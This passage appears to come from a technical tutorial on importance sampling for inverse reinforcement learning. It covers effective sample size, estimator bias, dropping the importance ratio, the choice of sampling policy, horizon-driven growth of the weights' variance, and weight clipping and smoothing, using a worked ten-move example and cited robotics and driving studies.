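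Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the effective sample size is meant to be the number of samples drawn directly from the target that would give the same accuracy as the N weighted ones. That number depends on the variances of two estimates, which are usually impossible to compute, so the formula above relies on several approximations instead. They argue that these are too strong for the formula to be even a reasonable approximation, though they estimate that thousands of publications use it.

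Three of their criticisms apply directly to inverse reinforcement learning. The formula doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated, so it gives one value for all the features, even if the weighted samples estimate one feature average well and another very badly. It also uses only the samples' weights, so eight copies of the same trajectory would have an effective sample size of 8. Because the formula never goes below 1, it cannot show that an estimate has infinite variance. A high value therefore doesn't show that the estimate is good, although a low value is a clear warning.

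### Where the bias comes from

The estimate Ẑ(θ) of the partition function is unbiased if the sampling policy gives positive probability to every trajectory that the baseline allows. Its average over many sets of background samples would then approach Z(θ). LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, count the ease of estimating normalising constants among the technique's main advantages. A single estimate can still be far off. For the eight samples above, Ẑ(1) is 1,265, while the true value is 493.

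The dual contains ln Z(θ), and the estimate ln Ẑ(θ) is biased downward. The logarithm is concave, so overestimating Z raises it by less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it. For example, with a single background sample at θ = 1, Ẑ is e raised to the number of right moves. Its logarithm is therefore the number of right moves, which averages 5, while the true ln Z is 6.2. Since the dual subtracts this term, the approximate objective is too high on average, and the weights appear to explain the demonstrations better than they do.

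The normalised gradient is also biased, because it divides one random quantity by another. With one background sample, the weight cancels and the estimated average is that sample's count, which averages 5 whatever the value of θ. At θ = 1, the true value is 7.3, but the estimate averages 5.7 over all possible pairs of samples and 6.6 with eight samples.

The bias therefore pulls the estimated feature average toward the sampling policy's average. With eight samples, the estimated gradient at θ = 1 averages about 1.4, twice the true value, which would push the weight too high. The eight samples in the example push it too low because they happen to include a nine, a sampling error that is separate from the bias and here acts in the opposite direction.

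With more samples, the bias shrinks faster than the random error. Elvira and colleagues note that the bias and variance are both typically proportional to 1/N, so the squared bias, which contributes to the mean squared error, falls as 1/N². They add that the bias may be far from negligible when N is small or moderate. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives the same 1/N rate for the gradient of another log normalising constant, in a model of data with hidden variables. In the ten-move example, the bias doesn't yet follow this rate at eight samples. It falls from 1.6 with two samples to 0.7 with eight, whereas the 1/N rate would predict 0.4.

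*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) greatly reduces the bias without collecting more data or increasing the variance. It repeatedly resamples from the existing samples in proportion to their importance weights and combines the results into one estimate. This would not help much with the sample above, where the problem is that one rare trajectory turned up by chance.

### When nobody recorded the action probabilities

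Step 2 of the algorithm assumes that someone recorded the probability of each action. This is easy if the background samples come from a program that picks actions at random. It is harder if they are old logs, such as recordings of human drivers or of a controller whose code is lost, because these contain the states and actions but not the π(τ) needed for the importance weight.

A learner that doesn't know the sampling policy can estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a policy to the logs. In the ten-move example, 44 of the 80 recorded moves are to the right, so the learner would estimate the probability of a right move as 0.55. Using this estimate in the ratio raises the fitted weight from 0.76 to 0.96, closer to the true 1.39. The estimate helps here because it partly corrects for the surplus of right moves in the sample.

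That result depends on fitting a policy of the right form, with the same probability at every step. In a realistic problem the probabilities vary with the state, and the errors in estimating them multiply in the ratio. If the estimates are 10% too low at each of forty steps for one trajectory and correct for another, the first trajectory's weight is too large by a factor of almost 70. Errors that are the same for every trajectory cancel.

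Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) faced this problem with demonstrations in *Guided Cost Learning*. Their method updates its sampling policy during learning and adds the demonstrations to the background samples. The expert's action probabilities are unknown, so they treat the demonstrations as draws from a single Gaussian distribution over trajectories and estimate its mean and variance. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes the resulting denominator as an equal mixture of the estimated demonstration density and the sampling policy's density.

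The same kind of mixture works for logs from several known policies. In that case, π(τ) is the average of the policies' probabilities for the trajectory, weighted by each policy's share of the samples. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) shows that estimates of the partition function from pooled samples remain unbiased. The dynamics still cancel because all the policies act in the same environment.

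To test their approximation, Finn and colleagues simulated a point mass moving to the origin. They generated 40 demonstrations from four known distributions with different starting positions, and measured the relative entropy between the learned trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps. The relative entropy was 230.66 when the weights used the true densities of the demonstrations, and 18% higher, at 272.71, when they used the estimated densities.

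They conclude that the estimation does very little harm in this domain and describe the first result as very close to the truth. That result is still a difference of 2.3 per time step. Two one-dimensional Gaussians of equal width differ by that much when their means are about two standard deviations apart, although here the total is spread over several dimensions. The test also suits the approximation because the true distributions were Gaussian. A single Gaussian would fit the behavior of human drivers who choose between two routes around an obstacle much less well.

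The other solution is to use the unknown logging policy as the baseline. Then U(τ) and π(τ) are equal for every trajectory, so the importance weight is exp(θ · f(τ)) and the learner needs no action probabilities. But the reward then describes only how the expert differs from the logging policy, and the learner cannot correct for this by adding ln U(τ) to the return, because U is unknown.

### The dispute over dropping the ratio

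Some methods weight samples by the exponential of the return alone, even though they don't present the sampling policy as a baseline. Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, learn a cost, which is a negative reward. They set the probability of each trajectory to the exponential of its negative cost, divided by the sum of the same exponential over the demonstrations and the sampled trajectories. The formula has no term for how likely the sampler was to produce each trajectory.

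In Aghasadeghi and Bretl's simulation, a point mass moves from one corner of a square to the opposite one, and the learner must recover the weights of six cost features. It has one optimal demonstration and 50 samples, made by adding noise to the parameters of the demonstrated movement. After each fit, the learner adds the trajectory that is optimal under the current cost and fits again. At each iteration, they take the trajectory with the lowest learned cost, excluding the demonstration, and measure how much its true cost exceeds the demonstration's. This excess shrinks over the iterations. They call the results preliminary and don't compare them with a version that keeps the ratio.

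Finn and colleagues say that Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013), also drop the ratio and sample near the demonstrations. Kalakrishnan and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems.

Finn and colleagues object that the resulting estimate of the likelihood is inconsistent, so it does not converge to the correct value even with unlimited samples. When they left out the ratio for both the demonstrations and the samples in a point-mass test, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but far too much variance. They conclude that the importance weights are crucial for recovering the right cost.

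Without the ratio, samples from π with weights exp(θ · f(τ)) represent a distribution proportional to D(τ) π(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)). This is the relative entropy model with the sampling policy as its baseline, which helps explain both positions. The estimate converges, but to the reward of that model. The ten-move problem shows the difference with unlimited samples, for sampling policies that move right with different probabilities.

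| Sampling policy's probability of moving right | Weight with the ratio | Weight without the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | −0.81 |

Without the ratio, the answer depends on who supplied the samples. In the second row, someone who assumed the weight of 0.54 fully described the expert and applied it to the uniform baseline would predict 6.3 right moves instead of eight.

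The same reasoning can explain the extra variance in the test by Finn and colleagues. Suppose the expert's and the sampler's movements vary around the same path, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Without the ratio, the cost accounts only for the difference between the two distributions. If both are Gaussian, the reciprocals of their variances subtract, which leaves 1 − 1/2.25 ≈ 0.56. A policy that follows this cost alone has a variance of 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8 instead of 1, but its mean is still correct, as in the experiment.

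It may also explain why methods without the ratio can work well for robot movements. If the samples are centred on the demonstrations, the lowest-cost path stays in the same place, so the error in the spread doesn't affect a robot that executes only that path. The ratio matters more when the sampler is centred somewhere else, when someone wants to interpret the weights as the expert's preferences, or when the learned cost must predict how often the expert does different things.

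The objection to dropping the ratio is strongest when the set of samples changes during learning, as in guided cost learning and the procedure of Aghasadeghi and Bretl. The implied baseline is then a mixture of everything sampled so far, and each new batch changes what the weights mean. With one fixed set of logs, dropping the ratio is a legitimate choice of baseline, as long as anyone using the reward knows about it. There is little reason to drop the ratio when the action probabilities are available. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), which uses sampled trajectories for automated driving, keeps the sampling density in both the gradient and the estimate of the partition function.

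## Choosing the policy that supplies the samples

Given enough samples, the estimator converges for any sampling policy that can produce every trajectory the baseline policy allows. At realistic sample sizes, though, the choice of policy can matter more than the number of samples.

### The ideal sampler

If the sampling policy produced trajectories with exactly the probabilities of the target distribution, every importance weight would equal Z(θ), so a single trajectory would give the partition function without error. Finn and colleagues identify this sampler as optimal and explain that it is difficult to design in advance because the target distribution depends on the reward, which the learner does not yet know.

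The ideal sampler also changes during learning, from the baseline policy at θ = 0 to the expert's behaviour at the end, if the model fits. In the ten-move example, a policy that moves right with probability 0.8 is ideal for the final weight, but at θ = 0 a thousand of its trajectories are worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. With a fixed set of samples, accuracy near the final weight matters more, because errors there determine where the procedure stops.

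If outcomes depend on chance, there may be no ideal policy. In the shortcut example, a trajectory that takes the shortcut and fails has an importance weight near zero under any sampling policy, so the weights cannot all be equal.

The target distribution is the ideal sampler only for estimating the partition function. To estimate the average of one feature, the best sampler picks each trajectory with probability proportional to its target probability times the distance between its feature count and the average. On the ten-move problem, this sampler would need about 40% fewer samples than the target distribution for the same accuracy. But each feature would need its own sampler, so the target distribution is a sensible aim when there are many features.

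### Too wide or too narrow

The ten-move example shows what a poor choice costs. Let p be the probability of moving right under the target distribution and q the probability under the sampling policy. With many samples, the effective sample size is about N divided by

(p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q))¹⁰

The expression in brackets is the average squared weight for one move, after the weights are scaled to have a mean of 1. The table gives the factor at the true reward weight, where p = 0.8. The last column compares the variance of the estimated number of right moves with the variance from the same number of samples drawn from the target distribution.

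| Sampler's probability of moving right | Factor that divides the sample size | Effective size of 1,000 samples | Variance of the estimated average, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 46 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 210 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 630 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 350 | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 21 | 430 |

The policy that moves right with probability 0.95 is the worst sampler in the table, even though it looks more like the expert than the uniform policy does. Under the uniform policy, the largest possible weight is 110 times the average. Under the 0.95 policy, each left move multiplies the weight by 4, so a trajectory of ten left moves would have a weight of about a million.

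The problem is also hard to detect. About 95% of the variance in the last row comes from trajectories with five or fewer right moves, which the 0.95 policy produces about once in 16,000 runs. A few hundred samples will almost certainly include none of them, so the estimates would look more stable than they are, and the effective sample size computed from the weights would be too high.

### Random actions

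Boularias and colleagues used uniformly random actions in their racetrack and gridworld tests. A uniformly random policy requires no skill or demonstrations, its action probabilities are known exactly, and it gives positive probability to every trajectory that the environment allows. They do not say which policy supplied the samples for their third test, ball-in-a-cup.

Random actions rarely look like skilled behaviour. Only 5.5% of the ten-move sequences have eight or more right moves, and the share falls as the task gets longer. On a robot, random commands often cancel out, so the arm stays near where it started. Finn and colleagues tested the older methods with samples from a controller that explores randomly around the initial state. One of their tasks was to insert a peg into a hole 0.1 metres deep. Samples that never get near the hole cannot help the learner distinguish a peg in the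 hole from a peg beside it. Collecting more samples generally did not improve the older methods. Finn and colleagues attribute this to drawing all the samples from the same distribution.

A policy that chooses actions uniformly does not visit states uniformly. *An Unsupervised C-Uniform Trajectory Sampler* (2025) trains a neural network to maximise the entropy of the next state, so that its action probabilities make the reachable states at each time step equally likely. The sampler is meant for control, but the same idea would help in reward learning.

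In the ten-move problem, a simple policy makes every possible number of right moves equally likely at every step. After t moves, r of them to the right, it moves right with probability (r + 1)/(t + 2). The factor that divides the sample size falls from 22 to 2.5, and the relative variance of the estimated average falls from 34 to 1.4, although the policy uses no information about the expert. The drawbacks are that designing such a policy requires knowing how actions change the state, and that the number of states to cover grows quickly with the number of variables.

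### Variations on the demonstrations

Another option is to start from the demonstrations, since the expert's behaviour is close to ideal for sampling. Kalakrishnan and colleagues do this in their path integral inverse reinforcement learning. Like Aghasadeghi and Bretl, they sample noisy variations of the demonstrated movement and look for the cost function that makes the demonstration most probable among them.

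The name comes from path integral control, a theory of noisy systems in which the probability of a trajectory under optimal control is proportional to the exponential of its negative cost. The theory assumes that the noise acts through the controls, and that using a control has a high cost where its noise is small.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues require demonstrations to be only locally optimal, meaning that each must be better than small variations of itself, though an entirely different movement may be better still. This suits human teachers, who often know a good way to do a task but not the best one. One application was choosing among the many arm postures that put a robot's hand in the same place. In an example from the Autonomous Motion Department of the Max Planck Society, where the work was done, a person moves the arm by hand into a preferred posture for grasping a flashlight.

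The samples provide information about small changes to the demonstration but little else. If the demonstration passes well clear of an obstacle, for example, none of its close variations hits the obstacle, and the learner gets no evidence that collisions are costly. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) object that such samples may not include enough varied bad behaviour to represent the task. Righetti also co-developed the 2013 method.

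Their simulations support the objection, with some caveats. A point mass had to reach a goal among one, four or five obstacles, and a seven-joint arm had to reach around four boxes. The path integral method used 20 noisy variations of a single demonstration. Its learned cost did not avoid obstacles, and it led to the goal only in the one-obstacle case. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method started with the same kind of samples and added the optimal trajectory under each new cost. It reached the goal in every case except the one with four obstacles.

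Mehrdad and colleagues describe the two older methods as very similar except for the iterative part, so the added trajectories probably explain much of the difference. But the iterative method also changes how sharply cost affects probability. The researchers attribute the path integral method's failure on the point mass to two features with opposing effects, a problem that better samples might not have fixed.

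Sampling from a controller fitted to the demonstrations is a more systematic variation. Finn and colleagues used such a controller as their other source of samples for the older methods. It draws each action from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state. Its motion usually follows the average demonstration and varies more where the demonstrations differ more. Unlike a handful of recorded demonstrations, the controller can produce any number of trajectories, with known action probabilities.

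The risk is that the fitted controller varies too little. Suppose the target distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in some direction, and the sampler has the same mean and standard deviation s. The factor that divides the sample size is

s² / √(2s² − 1)

which becomes infinite as s falls to 0.71. A standard deviation estimated from ten demonstrations is below this threshold about 12% of the time. With twenty independent directions of movement, at least one is below it 93% of the time. Widening the controller by 20% beyond the true spread costs a factor of only 1.05 per direction, or 2.7 over all twenty, so it is a cheap precaution. Widening it by 50% costs a factor of 1.2 per direction, but about 40 over twenty.

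### Motion planners and ordinary people

A self-driving car already has a planner, which is software that generates possible trajectories. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses such a planner as the sampler. The planner finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a real car could follow them, and gives each path a range of speed profiles. At a junction, it generates separate profiles for yielding and for going first. It produces long, realistic trajectories, which random steering and braking would almost never produce.

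The planner runs once, before learning, and takes about a minute to produce all the samples. With these samples, learning a reward from 80 recorded drives through a roundabout took 6 minutes, compared with 40 for guided cost learning, which generates new samples at every iteration. The reward learned from the planner's samples also predicted the held-out drives better, with an average error of 0.21 metres against 3.73. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampler, because guided cost learning also had to learn its own features with a neural network, and Wu and colleagues suggest that 80 drives were too few for that.

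A multi-stage planner like this one doesn't readily give the probability of each trajectory, so Wu and colleagues weight the samples by the exponential of the return alone. To keep clusters of similar trajectories from dominating, they divide the feature space into bins and resample until each bin has roughly the same number. This step reduced the average prediction error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for cars driving freely, but raised it slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, for cars merging into traffic. The recorded drives became more probable under the model in both cases.

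The learner still needs the sampling policy's action probabilities when the samples are divided equally among bins. On the ten-move problem, taking equal numbers of samples for each count of right moves from zero to ten, and weighting them only by the exponential of the return, gives a reward weight of 0.38 instead of 1.39. Binning gives every count the same number of samples, although 252 sequences have five right moves and only one has ten. The learned weight therefore describes how the expert differs from a baseline spread evenly over feature values. The policy with probability (r + 1)/(t + 2) also produces equal numbers of samples for each count, but its action probabilities are known, so the learner can correct for them and recover 1.39.

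The planner also discards every path that would lead to a collision. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it builds in a constraint that human drivers respect and leaves fewer trajectories to sample. However, the resulting reward cannot be relied on to score collisions correctly. It is safe to use with the same planner but dangerous with an optimiser that lacks the collision check.

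Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Planning on the fast lane*, also use a driving planner, which samples steering and acceleration in parallel on graphics processors. Before training, they run it with a random reward and store the trajectories. To make sure the set includes expert-like behaviour, they replace each recorded drive with the sampled trajectory closest to it. The reward is therefore fitted to the planner's approximation of the drive, so the samples must be dense enough to include a close match. *Driving with Style* (2019) also uses a planner's samples to approximate the partition function, and prunes them so that several different manoeuvres remain.

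Samples can also come from recordings of less skilled people, which researchers have used for table tennis. Ordinary players can supply long, physically possible and fairly sensible behaviour, so no one has to build a controller. In the ten-move example, someone who moves right 70% of the time is an excellent sampler, with a factor of 1.6.

The main obstacle is that the players' action probabilities are unknown, so the learner must estimate them or accept the players as the baseline. The players also share habits with the expert. If everyone in the recordings stays behind the table, the learner cannot infer from the samples whether the expert prefers to stay there. Because people tend to avoid serious mistakes, the recordings can also lack the bad examples that Mehrdad and colleagues found useful.

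### Pooling several policies

The learner can pool trajectories from several policies and compute their importance weights using the mixture of those policies as the sampling distribution, as Finn and colleagues do with samples from successive controllers.

Sampling from a mixture of policies limits how large the weights can get. If one policy supplied a share α of the samples, the mixture probability of any trajectory is at least α times its probability under that policy. The weight is therefore at most 1/α times what it would be if that policy had supplied all the samples. A trajectory can get a very large weight only if it is improbable under every policy in the pool.

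The two worst samplers in the table show how much this can help. Suppose half the samples come from the uniform policy and half from the one that moves right with probability 0.95. Used alone, these policies have factors of 22 and 48. When the pooled samples are weighted against the mixture, the factor is 2.7, and the largest possible weight is 5.1 times the average. The uniform policy supplies the trajectories with several left moves, and the other policy supplies those with nine or ten right moves. The estimated average is about as accurate as one computed from samples of the target distribution itself.

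This works only if the learner uses the mixture probability. If it divides each trajectory's weight by the probability under the policy that produced it, the factor is 35, the average of the factors for the two policies. When the 0.95 policy produces a rare trajectory with many left moves, that trajectory still gets a very large weight, even though the uniform policy produces such trajectories regularly.

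The pool can also include demonstrations, as in guided cost learning. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* recommends this because the variance can be very high when the sampler misses trajectories with a high return. One of its options is to use the current model's probabilities for the demonstrations. If demonstrations make up half the pool, no weight can then exceed twice the partition function. The estimate can still be biased if the current model describes the demonstrations badly. The model's probabilities also depend on the partition function, so the learner needs an estimate of it to compute the weights.

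### Samplers built on model predictive control

Much recent work generates samples with model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead, takes the first action, and plans again from the new state. A common version is model predictive path integral control, which *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes in three steps: draw random sequences of controls, weight each one by its predicted cost, and use the weighted average as the plan. The weights are exponentials of the negative cost, as in the target distribution, so the planner concentrates on the trajectories that contribute most to the partition function.

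*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts this planner from successive states along the task. At each state, it compares a short planned stretch with what the expert did next and estimates the gradient by importance sampling. Keeping the stretches short limits how much the weights vary. Unlike running a policy from the initial state, the method needs a simulator that can be reset to each of these states.

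*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) uses the same planner and adjusts the sampling distribution after each observed step of the expert's behaviour. Its theory requires the sampling density to stay above zero. A Gaussian with fixed variance satisfies this when the controls have limits, but the density can still be very low. For a control between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the density at one limit can be about 3,000 times lower than at the peak, and over forty steps the ratio can reach e³²⁰.

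A broad component in the mixture provides more practical protection. *GEM-MPC* (2026) builds on planners that draw some candidate trajectories from a learned policy and the rest from a wide Gaussian. This mixture is meant for planning under a known reward, but the pooling argument also applies to reward learning. The learned policy supplies good trajectories, and the Gaussian limits the weights of trajectories the policy would rarely sample.

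*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) uses the path integral planner as the policy inside reward learning. It analyses the planner using an optimisation problem that minimises expected cost plus a penalty on relative entropy from a prior policy. This prior has the same role as the baseline policy in the 2011 objective. When the prior is uniform, the penalty favours policies with higher entropy.

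Mehrdad and colleagues generate samples with an optimal control solver instead of drawing them at random. At each iteration, the solver finds the best trajectory under the current cost function, and the learner compares it with the demonstration. Early cost functions are poor, so early trajectories can run straight through obstacles, and the learner uses them to find out what to penalise. On the robot arm, the method used 14 samples, compared with 20 for the path integral method and 55 for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method. The trajectory from its learned cost function had a true cost 14% above the optimum, compared with 18% for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method.

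The method's performance depends on more than its sampler. When Mehrdad and colleagues removed its regularisation, its use of partial trajectories and its check on each update, it failed to learn a good cost for the four-obstacle task. Because a solver's output has no sampling probability to divide by, the method omits the importance ratio. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to human arm movements, with seven candidate costs whose weights can change between phases of a movement.

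All these planners need a model or simulator to predict the effect of each control sequence, so they lack the main advantage of the 2011 method. They also generate new samples as the reward changes.

Language models make it easier to do without a planner, because they compute the probability of every token they generate. *rePIRL* (2026) uses expert solutions to learn a reward for reasoning steps. It draws its background samples from a language model that is not yet optimal under the current reward, corrects for this with importance weights, and trains the model alongside the reward.

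## How long trajectories inflate the variance of the weights

An importance weight is a product with one factor per step, so a small mismatch between the sampling policy and the target distribution compounds along the trajectory. A sampler that works for the ten-move example can therefore become useless at 40 or 100 steps, the trajectory lengths on which Boularias and colleagues tested their method.

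### Two sources of variance

The log of an importance weight has two parts, the summed logs of the action-probability ratios and the return. If the sampling policy and the baseline policy are the same, the first part is zero for every trajectory, but the weights still vary because the returns do. All the variance in the eight-sample example came from the return.

The two parts of the log weight can also cancel. Suppose the sampling policy moves right with probability 0.8, as the target distribution does at the true reward weight of ln 4. A right move adds ln(0.5/0.8) + ln 4 ≈ 0.92 to the log weight, and a left move adds ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92, so every trajectory has the same weight. A good sampler has ratios that vary in the opposite direction to the return, so constant ratios are not a goal in themselves.

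The variance from the return grows with the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but squares the exponential of the return. On the racetrack of Boularias and colleagues, reaching the finish line earns a reward of 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, so finishing at step 35 multiplies a trajectory's weight by about 34. Doubling all the rewards would raise that factor to about 1,100.

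The scale of the reward describes how consistently the expert acts, so the learner can't simply choose a small one. An expert who moves right 80% of the time has a reward weight of 1.39, and one who does so 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. The importance weights vary more when the expert is more consistent.

### Growth with the horizon

Now let the agent make H moves instead of ten, with an expert who still moves right 80% of the time. The moves are independent, so the factor that divides the sample size is the one-move factor raised to the power H:

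(0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5)ᴴ = 1.36ᴴ

When the sampler and baseline are both uniform, the one-move factor for a reward weight θ is 1 + tanh²(θ/2). It is 1 when θ = 0, 1.81 for the expert who moves right 95% of the time, and close to 2 for an expert who almost never moves left.

| Horizon | Factor that divides the sample size | Exponential of the relative entropy | Random runs needed, on average, for one that matches the expert's average |
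|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 7 | 18 |
| 50 | 4.7 million | 15,000 | 84,000 |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹³ | 230 million | 1.8 billion |

A better sampler lowers the base of the exponential, but the growth is still exponential. A policy that moves right 70% of the time has a factor of about 1.05 per move, which compounds to about 10 after 50 moves and 105 after 100.

*X-MEN* (2022) gives a general expression for the variance of the estimated gradient in inverse reinforcement learning. The expression contains each trajectory's squared probability under the target, divided by its probability under the sampler. Trajectories that the target favours and the sampler rarely produces therefore dominate the variance.

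Dividing by the total weight doesn't prevent the growth either. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an agent that moves around a ring of states. The policy that supplies the data moves clockwise with probability ρ, and the policy being evaluated moves counterclockwise with probability ρ. With ρ = 0.8, each extra step multiplies the mean squared weight by 3.25. The error of the self-normalised estimate grows at the same exponential rate.

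### How many samples are enough

The variance gives a pessimistic answer to this question. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is roughly e^L, where L is the relative entropy of the target distribution with respect to the sampling distribution. For the H-move problem,

L = H × (0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)) ≈ 0.193 H

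which gives the third column of the table.

Write ρ(τ) for a trajectory's probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampler, so that L is the average of ln ρ under the target. The first theorem says that with e^(L+t) samples, the expected error is at most the root mean square size of the quantity being averaged, multiplied by

e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(ln ρ > L + t/2)

where the probability is again under the target. With e^(L−t) samples, by contrast, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong for at least some quantities. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimate, which is the one that relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses.

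For instance, suppose the learner has 10,000 random trajectories of 100 moves. The theorem implies that, with a probability of at least 99%, none of them has 77 or more right moves, although about 81% of trajectories from the target do. The best of the 10,000 usually has about 69, so no reward weight can raise the estimated average number of right moves to the expert's 80.

The threshold is not sharp, because ln ρ varies from one trajectory to another. In this problem its standard deviation is 0.55√H, and a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the required sample size by 50 at 50 moves and by about 260 at 100. The estimate of about 230 million at 100 moves therefore ranges from about one million to 60 billion within one standard deviation. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) similarly notes that the theorems are more precise than the single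 threshold in the 2015 abstract, because they include the probability that ln ρ is far from its average.

### Why the two measures differ

The variance-based factor is the average of ρ under the target. The other measure averages ln ρ and then takes the exponential, so very large weights affect it much less. It never exceeds the variance-based factor.

At 50 moves, about two thirds of the variance-based factor comes from trajectories with 47 or more right moves. These make up only 0.6% of the target distribution, and leaving them out would change the average number of right moves from 40 to 39.96. The variance is enormous because such a trajectory very rarely appears in a sample but dominates the estimate when it does. Most sets of samples contain none, and their estimates are hardly any less accurate as a result.

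Ten million random runs would give a much better estimate than two trajectories from the target distribution, even though the variance-based factor implies an effective sample size of only 2. The runs would typically include some with as many as 43 right moves, and about 90% of trajectories under the target distribution have 43 or fewer.

Chatterjee and Diaconis use binomial distributions, the same mathematics as the H-move problem, to show that sample sizes based on the variance can be unnecessarily large. How far the two measures' sample sizes differ depends on the problem. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability of rare events in systems with little noise and finds that, as the noise shrinks, the sample sizes from both measures grow at the same rate. For a perfectly consistent expert in the H-move problem, both equal 2ᴴ, the average number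 of random runs needed to produce the expert's one trajectory. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both kinds of measure.

For inverse reinforcement learning, the lower figure is the better guide to whether a fixed set of samples could work. It still grows exponentially with the horizon, so sampling random actions on a robot is likely to be impractical at 100 steps.

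### What discounting does

Discounting limits the second source of variance by shrinking the later terms of the return. With γ = 0.99, a feature that lies between 0 and 1 at each step has a count of at most 100, however long the trajectory is. This bound alone is not much use, because at θ = 1.39 the largest weight can still be 10⁶⁰ times the smallest.

The actual effect is smaller than the bound. If we keep the reward weight at ln 4 and discount the right moves, the sample size is divided by about 66,000 at 50 moves and 9 million at 100. The divisor levels off at about 200 million, the same as for 62 undiscounted moves.

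Discounting does not scale down the action-probability ratios. Late in a long trajectory the discounted reward is negligible, so the target distribution returns to the baseline and moves right half the time. If the sampler still moves right 70% of the time, each move multiplies the second moment of the weights by 1.19, which comes to a factor of 37 million over 100 moves. The same sampler was an excellent choice without discounting, but a sampling policy for a discounted reward should drift back toward the baseline as the trajectory goes on.

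### Why the diagnostics can look healthy

In the H-move problem, the effective sample size gives a warning, because the weights rise steadily with the number of right moves and the best run always stands out. The effective sample size fails as a warning when the reward depends on something that no sample contains.

Suppose the agent makes ten random moves, each left or right, and the only feature is a bonus for moving right all ten times. With a reward weight of 6.93, the target distribution earns the bonus half the time. A random run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning it, so there is a 91% chance that none of 100 runs do. In that case, all 100 weights are equal and the effective sample size computed from them is 100, whereas the formula based on the true variance of the weights gives 0.4. The learner would then predict that the agent never earns the bonus.

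Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar construction, in which a single outcome holds about half of the target's probability. They also consider a test that estimates the variance from the samples and declares success when the estimate falls below a tolerance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which this test will very probably have declared success. The theorem is mainly conceptual, since for a tolerance of 0.1 the guaranteed sample size is around 10³⁰³. But they also show the test failing in practice, on a problem equivalent to 100 moves with an expert who moves right 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

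They think self-normalised diagnostics, such as the effective sample size, may fail in the same way, but they have no proof. They suggest instead measuring the share of the total weight held by the largest single weight, averaged over many sets of samples, and accepting an estimate when this share is below a threshold such as 1%. In the eight-sample example at θ = 1, the largest share was 80%. This diagnostic was stable and correctly detected the problem in their 100-move test, but it also fails on the single-outcome construction. It also needs new sets of samples, which a learner with one fixed set doesn't have.

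The average of U(τ)/π(τ) provides a partial check on a fixed set of trajectories. If the sampling policy can take every action that the baseline can, the expected value of this ratio is exactly 1. A sample average far below 1 means that the set lacks trajectories the baseline would often produce. The check tests only the ratios, so it passes in the bonus example, where the sampling policy and baseline are the same and every ratio is 1.

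### Clipping, smoothing and tempering

Clipping puts an upper limit on the weights. Suppose that in the ten-move problem we give trajectories with nine or ten right moves the same weight as those with eight. At the true reward weight, the factor that divides the sample size drops from 22 to 6, but the estimated average number of right moves is 7.4 instead of 8, even with unlimited samples. The gradient there is therefore positive, so the learner overestimates the reward weight. If the limit rises with the number of samples, for example in proportion to its square root, this bias eventually disappears.

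Pareto smoothing changes the largest weights less abruptly. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to the largest weights and replaces each with the value the fitted curve predicts for its rank. This reduces the influence of a single lucky trajectory. The fit also yields a shape parameter that describes how heavy the tail is, and users commonly distrust the estimate when this parameter exceeds about 0.7. The bias depends on how well the curve fits the tail. Smoothing changes only the weights of trajectories already in the sample, so if the best of 10,000 runs has 69 right moves, the smoothed average is still below 69.

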